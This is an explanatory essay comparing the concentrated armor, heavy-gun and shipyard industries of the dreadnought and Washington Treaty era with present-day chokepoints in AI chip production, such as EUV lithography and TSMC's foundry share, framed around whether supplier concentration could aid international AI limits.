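# Armor, heavy-gun and capital-shipyard chokepoints compared with semiconductor chokepoints

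## Background: naval limits, AI chips and the meaning of a chokepoint

In the age of the battleship only a few firms, among them Vickers and Armstrong in Britain, Krupp in Germany and Bethlehem in the United States, could make thick armor, the heaviest naval guns and the hulls that carried them. The chips that train and run advanced AI also depend on a few firms. ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Some people who want international limits on AI hope that the small number of chip suppliers will make such limits easier to reach and enforce. The battleship case is a precedent for that hope only if the small number of armor and gun makers helped the naval powers reach or enforce their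 limits.

### Capital ships and the Washington Treaty

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest armored, big-gun warships of their day. Battlecruisers generally gave up some armor for speed. Modern battleships were called dreadnoughts after HMS Dreadnought, the British ship that introduced an all-big-gun main armament in 1906. Navies compared their strength by their capital ships, which were few enough to list by name.

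In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, convened the conference that produced the Washington Treaty. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name 70 existing capital ships that the five members could keep: 22 British, 18 American and ten each for the other three. It also caps the total capital-ship tonnage that each member could eventually hold as new ships replaced old ones, and sets separate caps for aircraft carriers.

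| Member | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio, with the US at 5 | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty barred new capital ships from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns of more than 16 inches in caliber. It measured tonnage by "standard displacement", the weight of the ship fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Because the size limit applied only to new ships, Britain could keep HMS Hood at 41,200 tons. For ships built later, the treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. This low threshold stopped members from getting around the limits by building a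 20,000-ton ship, calling it a cruiser and leaving it out of the total.

The members also abandoned their existing building programs and agreed to lay down no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with some exceptions. Britain could build two, the United States could finish two already under construction, and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the members had to remove the guns, and either the side armor or the engines, from ships due for scrapping under the initial cuts.

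Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history for the US Navy, attribute the five powers' agreement mainly to money and voters. France and Italy had war damage to repair, the United States had fallen into recession, and the public in the Western democracies blamed earlier arms races for the war. Japan also had economic troubles, but it disliked its ratio and gave way only when it could not persuade the others to change their position. None of these motives depends on how many firms could roll armor plate. The treaty limits ships, and a few supplier clauses restrict what members could build for, or transfer to, other states, but it does not limit the output of plate or the number of gun works. The text alone therefore does not settle whether concentrated industry helped, and evidence that it did would have to come from elsewhere, such as the bargaining or the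 ease of checking compliance.

### Why AI developers need so many chips

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center processors. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a useful time, so developers divide the work among many thousands. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages: pretraining, which produces a raw model of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches that model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Both take computing power, and so does serving customers afterwards. Research takes a great deal more of it, because developers find better methods largely by trying ideas on real hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which progress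 in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a developer keeps its researchers but loses half its research computing, progress in this model falls by about 27 percent, since 0.5^0.45 is roughly 0.73. The exponents are a modeling choice, and Tadepalli offers the equation as one of several ways to represent the relationship. The 27 percent figure seems less certain than the qualitative point that researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work.

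Governments restrict AI chips because their computing power also has military uses. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives its reasons in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency fears that rivals will use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and to spy on and disrupt computer networks. (Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" for what is usually called "artificial intelligence".) Earlier rules already required a license to ship advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to such companies. Battleships raised no closely similar problem, because a navy could not use a dreadnought's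 guns remotely.

### What makes a production step a chokepoint

The word "chokepoint" often means little more than "only a few firms make this". That is too loose for comparing battleships with chips. A production step is a chokepoint when it meets four conditions:

1. The step is essential, with no adequate way to make the product without it.
2. Very few producers can perform it.
3. A government, or a small group of governments acting together, can direct those producers.
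4. The rival has no such producer of its own and cannot replace the missing supply in time.

Concentration meets only the second condition, which one can usually establish by counting firms. The fourth condition requires a judgment about a foreign industry several years ahead, which is much harder to make with confidence.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, an article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the scholarly source for most current discussion of chokepoints. They start from firms that seek efficiency and have no interest in coercing anyone. A bank gains most by joining the payment network that other banks already use, so networks tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs. No single user can then easily leave, and a government with authority over a hub has a source of power it did not have to create. It can cut an adversary off from the hub, which Farrell and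 Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

Farrell and Newman's clearest case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. When the United States and its European allies agree, they can get information from SWIFT and have it exclude a country's banks. Farrell and Newman find a different result on the internet, where the United States has collected vast amounts of intelligence from the companies and cables within its reach but lacks the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other states off. A government therefore needs jurisdiction over a hub as well as laws and agencies suited to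 the kind of pressure it wants to apply. Where several governments share control over the hubs, they have to act together.

One of their historical examples is Britain before the First World War, during the dreadnought race. Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure behind international trade. This gave it a chokepoint over messages, which it made extensive plans to use against enemy economies. Germany, its main naval rival, tried to develop wireless to get around Britain's hold on undersea cables.

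It is uncertain how well the theory fits factories, because Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet and mention supply chains mostly in passing. They also distinguish the power it describes from an older, simpler kind, in which one state buys a good from another and has no substitute supplier. A navy that ordered its battleships abroad was in that simpler position. Chips seem to fall somewhere in between. Chip designers in many countries rely on the same few plants, much as banks rely on SWIFT, but they stay mainly because another such plant is hard to build, and less because of the number of other customers. This matters for the fourth condition because a rival that wants to replace SWIFT must persuade thousands of banks to move at once, whereas one that wants to replace a foreign factory can work on a hard engineering problem alone, with public money if necessary.

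Farrell and Newman expect targets to respond. They note that after Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecom firm ZTE from global supply chains in 2018, the Chinese government began a major reconsideration of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on export controls, adds evidence from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In 1978 the official who had directed the Pentagon's export-control effort estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The CIA reported soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The article argues that controls on China will also weaken as China adapts and America's partners tire of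 the cost. That is a forecast, and the Soviet economy was a very different target. Still, an estimate in years is useful because denial usually delays a target rather than stopping it. The phrase "in time" in the fourth condition means little without specifying how long the delay is and what the denying state needs it for.

### Four advantages that concentration may give

A concentrated industry can be useful to a state, or to its own firms, in several ways that writers on chokepoints tend to conflate.

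Power over price has the fewest requirements, and it doesn't depend on denying a rival supply. A few sellers can charge more than they could in a market with many sellers, especially if they agree on prices, and they can do this to their own government as easily as to a foreign one.

Denial leverage, the power to stop a rival from getting a capability by refusing to supply it, needs all four of the conditions above. Refusal achieves little if the rival can turn to a domestic producer or a neutral seller.

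Bargaining strength is the ability to obtain concessions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". Denial leverage is an obvious source of bargaining strength, since a state can offer to continue or resume supply. Another source is the ability to outbuild other states, which a state can use in bargaining even if it supplies them with nothing. Before the Washington conference, President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 additional first-line vessels, which, according to Somogyi and Blanton, would have taken the US fleet past the British.

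Visibility means knowing what a rival is making or buying. Concentration can improve it because there are fewer plants to watch and a dominant supplier has records of its customers. A government can gain visibility without denying a rival anything. For example, the November 2026 chip rule newly requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if certain reports reach the government. Those companies can still ship the chips, and the government learns more about where they go.

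A market with few suppliers can be easy to inspect and prone to overcharging without giving any country the power to cut off a rival. Suppose that only four foundries in the world can cast a certain ship's propeller, each with a quarter of the market, and that two are in country A and two in its rival, country B. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 4 × 25² = 2,500, compared with 10,000 for a pure monopoly and close to zero for a market of many small firms. The four owners could collude to overcharge both navies, and an inspector would have only four sites to visit. But if A banned sales to B, B's navy could order from its own two foundries, so A has no denial leverage. If all four foundries were in A, with the same shares, the measure would still be 2,500, but a ban would leave B unable to get new propellers until it built a foundry. If that took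 seven years and B had a two-year stock, B would be without propellers for about five years.

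## How armor, heavy guns and battleship hulls were made, and by whom

Steelworks made a dreadnought's armor plates, gun factories made its gun barrels, and shipyards built its hull. Engineering shops built the mountings, which were the armored turntables and machinery that aimed and loaded the guns. A yard that already built large merchant ships could move to battleship hulls fairly quickly. Thick armor and heavy mountings were much harder to start making, and few firms anywhere could make them, so they are the best candidates for chokepoints.

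### Cemented armor

An armor plate needs a hard face to break up the shell and a tough back to hold the plate together. Extra carbon makes steel harder but also more brittle, so a uniform plate could not do both jobs well. British makers tried compound armor, which joined a steel face to a wrought-iron back. In September 1890 the US Navy tested a British compound plate at Annapolis against two French plates, one of plain steel and one of steel alloyed with nickel. Each plate was 10.5 inches thick and took four 100-pound shells at 2,075 feet per second and one 210-pound shell at 1,850. Rear Admiral Charles O'Neil reported in *Evolution of Armor Plate* (Marine Review, 1900) that every shell went through the compound plate. Both French plates stopped all the shells, but the plain steel cracked badly and the nickel steel did not crack.

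The American inventor H. A. Harvey found a way to give a single plate a hard face. Smith's *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour* reprints a 1937 US Navy manual that explains the method. Workers packed charcoal against one side of a nickel-steel plate and kept it very hot for two to three weeks. This treatment, known as carburizing or cementing, raised the carbon content at the surface from about 0.2 percent to more than 1 percent, and the effect faded out about an inch down. When the workers then quenched the plate, the face became very hard and the back stayed tough.

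O'Neil directed an early attempt at the Washington Navy Yard in January 1891. After about 100 hours in the furnace, the sand, tiles and brick had fused around the plate. Two yokes of oxen could not move it, and a large gang of men needed five hours to drag it out. When cold water hit the upper face, the plate curled up at the edges. Later crews solved both problems by putting the plates on iron cars and spraying both sides, but nobody could have learned much of this from a patent.

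About 1893 the German firm Krupp made three changes to Harvey's process. It added chromium as well as nickel, and worked out how to cast and forge very large ingots of the alloy, which other steelmakers had tried and failed to do. It supplied the carbon by passing hot gas over the plate, although most makers later went back to solid material. It also hardened the plate much more deeply. Steel becomes very hard when quenched only if it is above a critical temperature. Krupp's workers buried the back of the plate in clay or loam, heated the exposed face quickly, and waited until the steel reached that temperature to a depth of 30 to 40 percent of the plate's thickness. Then they pulled the plate out and quenched it with a spray. On a 12-inch plate this gave a hard layer about 4 inches deep.

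The manual describes the full sequence as American works carried it out in the 1930s. The description probably fits the dreadnought era too, since *Armour Plate*, a later encyclopedia article, reports no substantial change in the process after 1910.

1. Furnace crews melted pig iron with ore or scrap and cast an ingot containing about 3.9 percent nickel and 2 percent chromium. The ingot for a plate on the ship's side weighed about 200,000 pounds, and the one for the front of a three-gun turret about 425,000.
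2. A hydraulic press squeezed the reheated ingot to about a third of its thickness. One press in the manual could exert 10,000 tons. The crew cut away the part of the ingot where impurities had collected.
3. After a slow heating to relieve strains in the metal, workers carburized the face. Large plates took 10 to 14 days.
4. They pressed the plate again to nearly its final thickness, treated it with heat to toughen it, rough-machined it and bent it to the curve of the ship.
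5. They heated the face above the critical temperature and hardened it with a spray of water or oil.
6. The Navy chose one plate from each group of 600 to 1,200 tons and fired two heavy armor-piercing shells at it. If the plate failed, the whole group went back for retreatment.
7. Workers corrected any remaining warp and machined the plates to their finished dimensions.

By the manual's figures, 11.9 inches of Krupp armor equaled about 13 inches of Harvey armor, 15.5 inches of nickel steel or 20 inches of wrought iron, so a ship could carry the same protection for far less weight. O'Neil had put Krupp's advantage higher, with 12 inches equal to 15 of Harvey, when he was urging Congress to pay for it. His figure appears in *Armor Plate for the Navy*, a pamphlet of about 1899 that argues the American steelmakers' side, and the later manual seems the safer guide. Krupp armor still did well in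 the trials of 1898. The Carnegie Steel Company's first Krupp plate, 6 inches thick, resisted perforation by a 6-inch gun at 2,360 feet per second. A 6-inch plate from Bethlehem took six shots from an 8-inch gun, at 1,621 to 1,823 feet per second, without cracking. Both firms had bought licenses from Krupp and sent experts to its works in Essen to learn the details, which Krupp kept secret instead of patenting.

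### Guns, mountings and hulls

Thickening a gun barrel does surprisingly little to strengthen it, because the pressure of the burning powder stretches the inner surface most. For a plain tube with inner radius *a*, outer radius *b* and internal pressure *p*, the stretching stress at the inner surface is

p × (b² + a²) / (b² − a²).

If *b* is twice *a*, the stress is 1.67*p*. Doubling the wall's thickness, so that *b* is three times *a*, lowers the stress only to 1.25*p*, and no thickness brings it below *p*.

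Gunmakers got around this by building the barrel in layers. They forged and bored an inner tube, then made outer tubes slightly too small to fit over it. Heating expanded the outer tubes enough to slide on, and as they cooled they shrank and gripped the inner tube. British makers also wound miles of steel ribbon around the inner tube under tension. Both methods squeezed the inner tube, and the powder gas had to overcome that squeeze before it could stretch the steel. Finally, the makers cut spiral grooves in the bore to spin the shell.

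These steps could be divided among different plants. In the United States, according to the steelmakers' pamphlet, private companies supplied forgings that they had already heat-treated and roughly machined. Government shops at the Washington Navy Yard and Watervliet Arsenal then machined the parts to size and assembled the guns.

The mounting was more complicated. The turret visible on deck was the top of a rotating structure that extended down inside the ship, with machinery to turn and elevate the guns and to hoist shells and powder to them. A 1909 newspaper article held by the National Library of New Zealand describes how one works built mountings. Fitters assembled the whole structure in a pit 30 feet deep and lowered the guns into place. They used to take everything apart for delivery and rebuild it inside the ship, but by 1909 the pits were beside the water, and a crane with a 170-foot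 arm lifted the turret, guns and machinery into the ship in one piece.

A shipyard needed a slipway long and strong enough to launch the hull, heavy cranes, and a deep basin in which to finish the ship. The navy needed a dock large enough to repair it. The larger hulls of the dreadnought era made many older slipways useless, but governments and shipbuilders replaced them within a few years. In Hansard (1910), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister estimated that Germany had gone from at most one or two suitable slipways to fourteen in two years. Austria-Hungary started from a smaller base, but by July 1909, according to Hansard, it had prepared two large slipways and was building a floating dock that could lift 23,000 tons.

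### The timetable of one dreadnought

HMS Thunderer was one of four extra ships that the British government committed to in July 1909, during public alarm over German shipbuilding. It displaced about 22,000 tons, carried ten 13.5-inch guns of about 76 tons each, and cost about £1.9 million. Thames Ironworks in London built the hull, although its yard had been practically closed for several years. The yard did not make heavy guns or mountings. In an answer recorded in Hansard, Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), named only three British works that could make the mountings: Armstrong's works at Elswick, Vickers, and the Coventry Ordnance Works. Five British firms rolled heavy armor.

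McKenna gave the Commons the order dates and first payments for the four ships in March 1910, and Hansard (1910) has the totals. Divided equally among the ships, the payments were:

| Item | Orders placed | First payments per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Gun mountings | December 1909 and January 1910 | £52,000 |
| Hull | January 1910 | £21,250 |
| Armor | January 1910 | £15,000 |
| Machinery | January 1910 | £15,000 |
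| Guns | December 1909 and January 1910 | £11,000 |

Mountings took about 46 percent of this early money. The table covers only payments due in the first few months, so this is not their share of the finished ship's cost, but it shows that the Admiralty thought it had to start with the mountings. It had provisionally ordered them for one of the four ships by late October 1909 (Hansard 1909), about six months before any of the four keels was due to be laid.

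McKenna reckoned on 24 months from laying the keel to commissioning, and up to 28 months from ordering the mountings. Because the mountings needed up to four months' more lead time, the Admiralty could order the hull and armor later without delaying the ship. The 24-month estimate was optimistic. HMS Vanguard had taken 23 months, but the opposition member Arthur Lee replied that the last six dreadnoughts had averaged 26.5, and he doubted that Thames Ironworks could keep to the schedule. Thunderer entered service in June 1912, about 26 months after its keel was laid and more than two months after the promised date. The dates alone do not show whether the yard or one of its suppliers caused the delay.

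Evidence from the rest of the period also points to guns and mountings as the slowest items to make. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, finds that a dreadnought's many turrets took longer to make than the ship itself. In 1906 the British naval attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, reported that six German yards could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship in two years. The British stayed calm because Germany could not use those yards fully without more guns and mountings. The Admiralty worried about the growth of Krupp's gun shops at Essen, where the firm spent more than 28 million marks on expansion between 1903 and 1908. The Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six capital ships a year. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany might soon manage eight or nine, an estimate Seligmann considers doubtful.

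HMS Dreadnought took only about fifteen months from keel to commissioning, partly because makers had already completed guns and turrets for other ships, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*. Hampshire Prints' *Royal Navy*, a print seller's history, adds that the Admiralty ordered Dreadnought's own guns and mountings in July 1905, before work on the hull began. Armstrong and Vickers then swapped in gun machinery that they had started for two earlier battleships. The builders saved time by avoiding the usual wait for mountings, so the case supports the general pattern.

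### Who could make each item in 1914

In the table below, "full" means domestic works could supply the item for the capital ships the navy was then building. "Partial" means the country could make the item but still relied on foreign-controlled works, imported parts or foreign makers for some of the supply. The grades are a matter of judgment, particularly for Italy, Russia and Japan. The table names only the main makers.

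| Country | Heavy armor | Heavy guns | Mountings | Hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Full: Vickers, Armstrong, John Brown, Cammell Laird, Beardmore | Full: Vickers, Armstrong, Coventry, Woolwich arsenal | Full: Vickers, Armstrong, Coventry | Full: royal dockyards and many private yards |
| Germany | Full: Krupp, Dillingen | Full: Krupp | Full: Krupp | Full: imperial yards, Schichau, Vulkan, Blohm & Voss, Weser |
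| United States | Full: Bethlehem, Carnegie, Midvale | Full: private forgings, finished at Washington | Full: Washington Navy Yard and private firms | Full: Newport News, New York Navy Yard and others |
| France | Full: Schneider, Saint-Chamond | Full: Ruelle state foundry, Schneider | Full: Schneider, Saint-Chamond | Full: Brest, Lorient and private yards |
| Austria-Hungary | Full: Witkowitz | Full: Škoda | Full: Škoda | Full: yards at Trieste and Fiume |
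| Russia | Full: Izhora, Mariupol | Partial: Obukhov, with Vickers for the largest guns | Partial: St Petersburg Metal Works, with some imported parts | Full: St Petersburg and Nikolaev yards |
| Italy | Partial: Terni | Partial: works tied to Armstrong and Vickers | Partial: works tied to Armstrong and Vickers | Full: Castellammare, La Spezia, Genoa |
| Japan | Partial: Kure | Partial: Kure, Muroran | Partial: Kure | Full: Yokosuka, Kure and private yards |

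Each of the eight great powers had at least partial capacity to make every item. All eight could build the hulls, and the partial capacity was mostly in armor, guns and mountings. Production was highly concentrated within each country, and in Germany one firm made all the heavy guns and mountings, but each power had its own small group of makers.

The Russian government built its own armor plant at Kolpino, near St Petersburg, because private investors were unwilling to risk money on armor. *Armor Plate for the Navy* puts the cost at $8 million to $10 million and says the plant was still incomplete in about 1899. Many of its plates had failed their firing trials, and the government had passed orders on to American and European firms. The pamphlet's emphasis on these failures served American steelmakers, who opposed a government armor plant in the United States. But it also acknowledges that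 Russia valued Kolpino as insurance against a war in which neutral countries could not sell it armor, and meant to keep the plant whatever the cost.

Russia did keep it. In June 1910 the Duma, the Russian parliament, voted £800,000 for dockyards and arsenals to support the construction of four dreadnoughts already under way. The money was to expand the Kolpino plant, by then usually called Izhora, build a new dock, and raise the Obukhov gun works' output to 36 twelve-inch guns a year. The Times' *Russian Naval Expenditure* (1910) gives Izhora's target as 130,000 tons of plate a year. This is hard to believe, because the US Navy had received or contracted for a total of 35,773 tons of armor by April 1900.

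### Why one buyer faced a few sellers

Much of a battleship builder's equipment also had civilian uses, since shipyards built merchant ships and steel furnaces made rails and girders. But no civilian customer wanted foot-thick plate with a hardened face, or a revolving turret, so the special presses, carburizing furnaces and assembly pits earned money only when a navy placed orders. This specialized equipment could also become obsolete quickly. At the US Navy's suggestion, Bethlehem installed a 125-ton hammer, the largest anyone had built, and replaced it with a 14,000-ton press after less than three years of use.

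Figures in the steelmakers' pamphlet show why a navy could support only a few armor plants. Carnegie's plant cost about $3 million without the land, and Secretary of the Navy Hilary Herbert allowed 10 percent of a plant's value each year for upkeep. That comes to $300,000 a year, whether the plant was busy or idle. Carnegie and Bethlehem each made only about 2,000 tons of armor a year, so upkeep added $150 to each ton, on top of $196 for labor and materials. If one of them had received all the orders, 4,000 tons a year, upkeep would have been $75 a ton. The makers wanted to justify a high price, and one senator thought 6 percent was enough. At that rate, upkeep is $90 a ton with two plants and $45 with one, so splitting the orders still doubles it.

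Orders were also irregular. Each of the three battleships that Congress authorized in 1898 needed about 2,730 tons of armor, more than either plant's average output for a year, and between such orders a plant might have almost no work. According to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, private firms in Britain received £0.8 million of naval orders for guns and munitions in 1907–08 and £5.2 million in 1913–14. State factories received between £1.1 million and £1.5 million a year throughout that period, so the private firms absorbed nearly all of the change. Vickers complained that it had spent heavily on new works during the South African War of 1899–1902 and received practically no government orders afterward.

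Lloyd-Jones and Lewis argue that the navy did not dictate terms to its suppliers, even in a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The large firms hired naval officers and politicians as directors and gained information and influence. The Admiralty also needed these firms, because state arsenals offered little alternative for gun mountings. McKenna admitted in March 1909, in a report preserved by Papers Past, that the arsenal at Woolwich had no plant to make them. The Admiralty also could not order a private firm to enlarge its works. In November 1908, before Parliament had approved any ships, it discussed the need for more capacity with Armstrong and Vickers, until then its only suppliers of heavy mountings. After further talks in February 1909, according to McKenna's account in Hansard, both firms began to add plant because they judged that orders were probable.

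The small number of sellers was partly the Admiralty's choice. In 1906 it wanted to keep its gun contracts with Armstrong and Vickers, and the Treasury had to rule that the new Coventry Ordnance Works could compete. John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield, three established steel and shipbuilding firms, owned Coventry. They planned a factory that could arm one battleship a year, at an estimated cost of £200,000, but received no Admiralty order for heavy mountings until 1909. In November 1910 about 90 percent of the factory's machines were at work and it was running a night shift, but it still lost £187,200 in 1911. Its losses from 1908 to 1911 came to £390,900, almost twice the estimated cost of building it. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame inefficient production, although the managing director, Reginald Bacon, had previously been the navy's Director of Naval Ordnance.

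## How AI chips are made, and by whom

In 1914 each great power could build most of a battleship within its own borders, but no country today can do the same for an AI accelerator. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using Dutch lithography machines that contain German mirrors and lasers. TSMC then packages the chips with memory that comes mostly from South Korea.

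The printing happens in a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin disc that holds many copies of the same chip, and the fab builds it up one patterned layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, gives the sequence for a single layer:

1. A machine deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
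2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the unwanted material.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions adjusts the electrical properties of the semiconductor.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist.

The fab then repeats the process for the next layer. A wafer can take up to six months and hundreds of steps to finish, and one line printed slightly out of place can ruin a chip.

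### Design and design software

Through the 1970s, engineers drew chip layouts by hand to suit one company's manufacturing process, so a design for one fab was useless in another. *The Geography of Compute*, a Root Nodes newsletter essay, dates the change to 1979, when Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published simplified design rules that did not depend on the fab. Software companies built on those rules during the 1980s, and engineers could then send a design as a file to any fab with a compatible process. A chip company therefore no longer needed its own fab, and Nvidia has never owned one.

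Three firms supply most of the software for designing advanced chips: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business run from the United States. Chinese firms sell tools that cover parts of the job.

More companies can design AI chips than can make them. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, tracks Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei and Cambricon in China. According to Root Nodes, Nvidia has almost the whole market for AI graphics processors, but that market excludes the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's in-house chips. Design is a poor candidate for a chokepoint, despite Nvidia's large sales, because China already has chip designers.

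### Lithography

Lithography sets a limit on how small a chip's features can be. The formula that engineers use, called the Rayleigh criterion, is

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lenses or mirrors can gather and focus. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else about the process, and engineers have pushed it close to its practical minimum. The remaining ways to print smaller features are to shorten the wavelength or widen the cone.

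The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture to about 1.35. With a *k*₁ of 0.32, they can print features of about 46 nanometers in one exposure. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an aperture of only 0.33, but they use light of 13.5 nanometers, so the same *k*₁ gives features of about 13 nanometers. The German optics maker ZEISS gives the same figure in *The light behind the digital age*. Newer "high-NA" EUV machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the limit to about 8 nanometers and fits about 2.8 times as many features into the same area.

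A fab can print features smaller than DUV's single-exposure limit by splitting one layer's pattern among several exposures. This takes more masks (the master copies of the pattern) and more steps, with more chances of misalignment. EUV can print many of these layers in one exposure. Fabs still print most layers with DUV and keep EUV for the most intricate ones.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* lists Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China as its competitors in the less advanced part of the DUV market. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines, the type that uses a film of water. It plans to raise both by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 and 170. Even so, the company expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews'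 *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026).

### Inside an EUV machine

No laser available to chipmakers emits enough light at 13.5 nanometers, so an EUV machine gets it from hot tin. A generator shoots molten tin droplets into a vacuum chamber at 70 meters per second, according to ASML. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* gives their diameter as about 30 micrometers. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, which gives the next pulse a larger target. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into a plasma at around 220,000°C, which emits the EUV light.

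The machine does this 50,000 times a second. At that rate, the droplets fly 1.4 millimeters apart, and the laser has 20 millionths of a second to hit each one twice.

The German firm Trumpf makes the laser, which ZEISS rates at 30 kilowatts and calls the most powerful industrial laser in the world. heise online's *EUV Lithography*, a German technology news report, says that the lasers and their amplifiers reach up to 40 kilowatts and that the source yields about 600 watts of EUV, so only between 1.5 and 2 percent of the laser's power becomes useful light. The exploding droplets also splash tin around the chamber, and this contamination was one reason EUV was not ready for production for years. Flattening the droplets first reduces the splatter, and ASML builds the chamber in modules so that technicians can clean it.

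Collecting the light is at least as difficult as making it. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a near vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Ordinary mirrors would absorb most of it too, so ZEISS and the Fraunhofer research institute IOF coat theirs with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. Each layer reflects a little light, and the spacing makes the reflected waves reinforce one another. The best mirrors reflect up to 70 percent of the light.

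The losses multiply from mirror to mirror. ASML does not disclose how much light reaches the wafer, but a path with ten reflections at 70 percent each would deliver 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. If the mirrors in a rival's copy of the machine reflected 60 percent, the same path would deliver 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This seemingly small difference in the mirrors would leave the copy with about a fifth as much light, and it would expose wafers far too slowly to pay for itself.

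The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, ZEISS says, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter. The complete optical system weighs 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts. ZEISS held a workshop on EUV with ASML, chipmakers and research institutes in 1995, built a prototype of the optics in 2010 and delivered the first production set in 2012. Phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2018. ZEISS has filed more than 1,500 patents along the way, but as with Krupp's armor, much of the skill probably isn't described in any patent.

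Anyone trying to copy ASML's EUV machines has to reproduce the work of several companies. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and many of the specialized EUV parts have only one supplier each. ASML has an exclusive contract with ZEISS's chip-optics subsidiary, and it tells investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if that subsidiary stopped supplying it for long.

A follower might not need 25 years, because it would know from the start that the method works and could hire people who have worked on it. But ASML is still improving the machine. It has tested a 1,000-watt source that fires three laser pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second. It expects to have the source ready for mass production by 2030, when a machine should expose 330 wafers an hour, up from about 220 today.

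### Etching, deposition and materials

The machines that deposit and etch films come from a wider group of firms. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first among chip-equipment makers, with revenue of $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Applied Materials and Lam, which are American, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese, all make both deposition and etching tools. Tokyo Electron also makes machines that apply and develop photoresist. KLA, an American firm, specializes in inspection. In China, Naura and AMEC sell etching and deposition tools, though mostly for less demanding work.

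Japan matters more in tools and materials than in finished chips. Its share of global chip production fell from roughly half in 1989 to under 10 percent by the late 2010s, according to Root Nodes, but the country still supplies about half of the world's photoresist and many of its wafers. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are leading photoresist makers, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are the largest wafer makers. A fab with working machines would still have trouble if it lost these suppliers.

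### Fabrication

A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. South Korea's Samsung had 6 percent, China's SMIC 5 percent, Taiwan's UMC 4 percent and the American firm GlobalFoundries 3 percent. These shares cover both simple and advanced chips and depend on how one defines the market. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's 2026 share to be 44 percent of a broader market that includes companies making their own designs.

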